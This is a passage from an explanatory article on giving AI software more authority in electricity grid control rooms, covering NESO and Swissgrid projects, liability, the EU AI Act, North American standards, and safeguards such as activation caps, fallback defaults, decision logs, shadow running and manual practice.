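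Switching lines is a promising use for AI because there are so many possible combinations. NESO found that existing optimisation programs are too slow for use within the day, particularly when they model voltage as well as power. A trained agent could quickly narrow thousands of switching options to a few, and a conventional program could check those in full before an engineer chose one.

NESO's AI tools are at an earlier stage than Swissgrid's. NESO's *Our Innovation projects* shows that the first phase of its scheduling adviser ended in February 2026 and a second runs from October 2026 to April 2027. NESO names the Smith Institute as its partner in a "Verification and Validation" project for Volta, but its project list has no entry under that name. The project has no published method or results, so it does not yet strengthen the case for giving the adviser more authority. The Smith Institute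 has also built forecasting and optimisation models for NESO, so somebody else should verify those.

### Who answers for a bad instruction

Automation doesn't remove an operator's responsibility. An interview in OGN, an oil and gas trade publication, puts liability with whoever authorised the software and its level of autonomy, though vendors may share it under their contracts. The same principle suits electricity: if one instruction in a batch of 200 is bad and the engineer had 0.3 seconds for each, the managers who set the time limit and approved the software should take the blame, not the engineer.

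The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in the supply of electricity. Developers of high-risk systems have to manage risks, keep logs and let people override or stop the system. They must also help users guard against "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output. The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

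It is unclear which control room tools the Act covers. Its introductory text describes safety components as systems that protect infrastructure but aren't needed for it to function. Software that detects dangerous voltages could fit that description. An optimiser that looks for the cheapest reserve arguably doesn't, even though a serious error could endanger the grid. Britain and Switzerland are outside the EU, so the Act doesn't directly govern how NESO and Swissgrid run their control rooms.

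In North America, NERC's mandatory standards require certified people in real-time operating jobs. Choi asks how AI would fit into that system, since certification tests a person's knowledge. NERC's guidelines are voluntary, as are the principles for AI in industrial control systems from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Wills summarises the CISA principles for power companies in *CISA’s AI Guidance to Power Plants*. Under these principles, companies should understand the technology, consider whether they need it, set up governance, and build in oversight and fail-safes.

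### Conditions for wider authority

The most direct protection is to limit what the software can do. Swissgrid could let the autopilot activate up to 300 MW in a quarter of an hour and require approval for more. The cap should be low enough for the grid to survive if the software activates the full amount in the wrong direction. A separate program should enforce the cap, so that one fault can't disable both the optimiser and its limit.

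The software also needs a safe default for when data is missing or its predictions go badly wrong. Local curtailment controllers can fall back to a fixed output that engineers have checked, but a national system has no single safe output. If the software holds its last instructions while demand rises by 3,000 MW an hour, the country is 500 MW short after ten minutes. The default therefore has to include an alarm and a simpler way to keep supply and demand balanced until a person takes over.

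Logs make it possible to investigate mistakes. NESO has acknowledged that improvements are hard to identify when the reasons for dispatch decisions are unclear. A useful log would record the software version, inputs, limits, recommendations, final instructions and any changes an engineer made, so that investigators could rerun the decision. Keeping the inputs is as important as keeping the result. ERCOT, for example, could not recalculate some prices after losing the original inputs.

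Shadow running should come before each increase in authority and again after a major change in market rules or equipment. Swissgrid's new prices could have made an earlier trial misleading even with the same software. The operator should decide in advance what result would count as a failure, because people will be tempted to explain away a bad week once a project has cost millions.

Manual operation has to remain possible in practice. With software making 96 per cent of activations, an operator who used to make 50 in a shift might now make two, possibly in unusually difficult conditions. Simulator training helps, but operators also need regular practice on the live grid. Switching the autopilot off for one day a month to provide that practice would, on Swissgrid's figures, cost about €1.9 million a year in lost savings.
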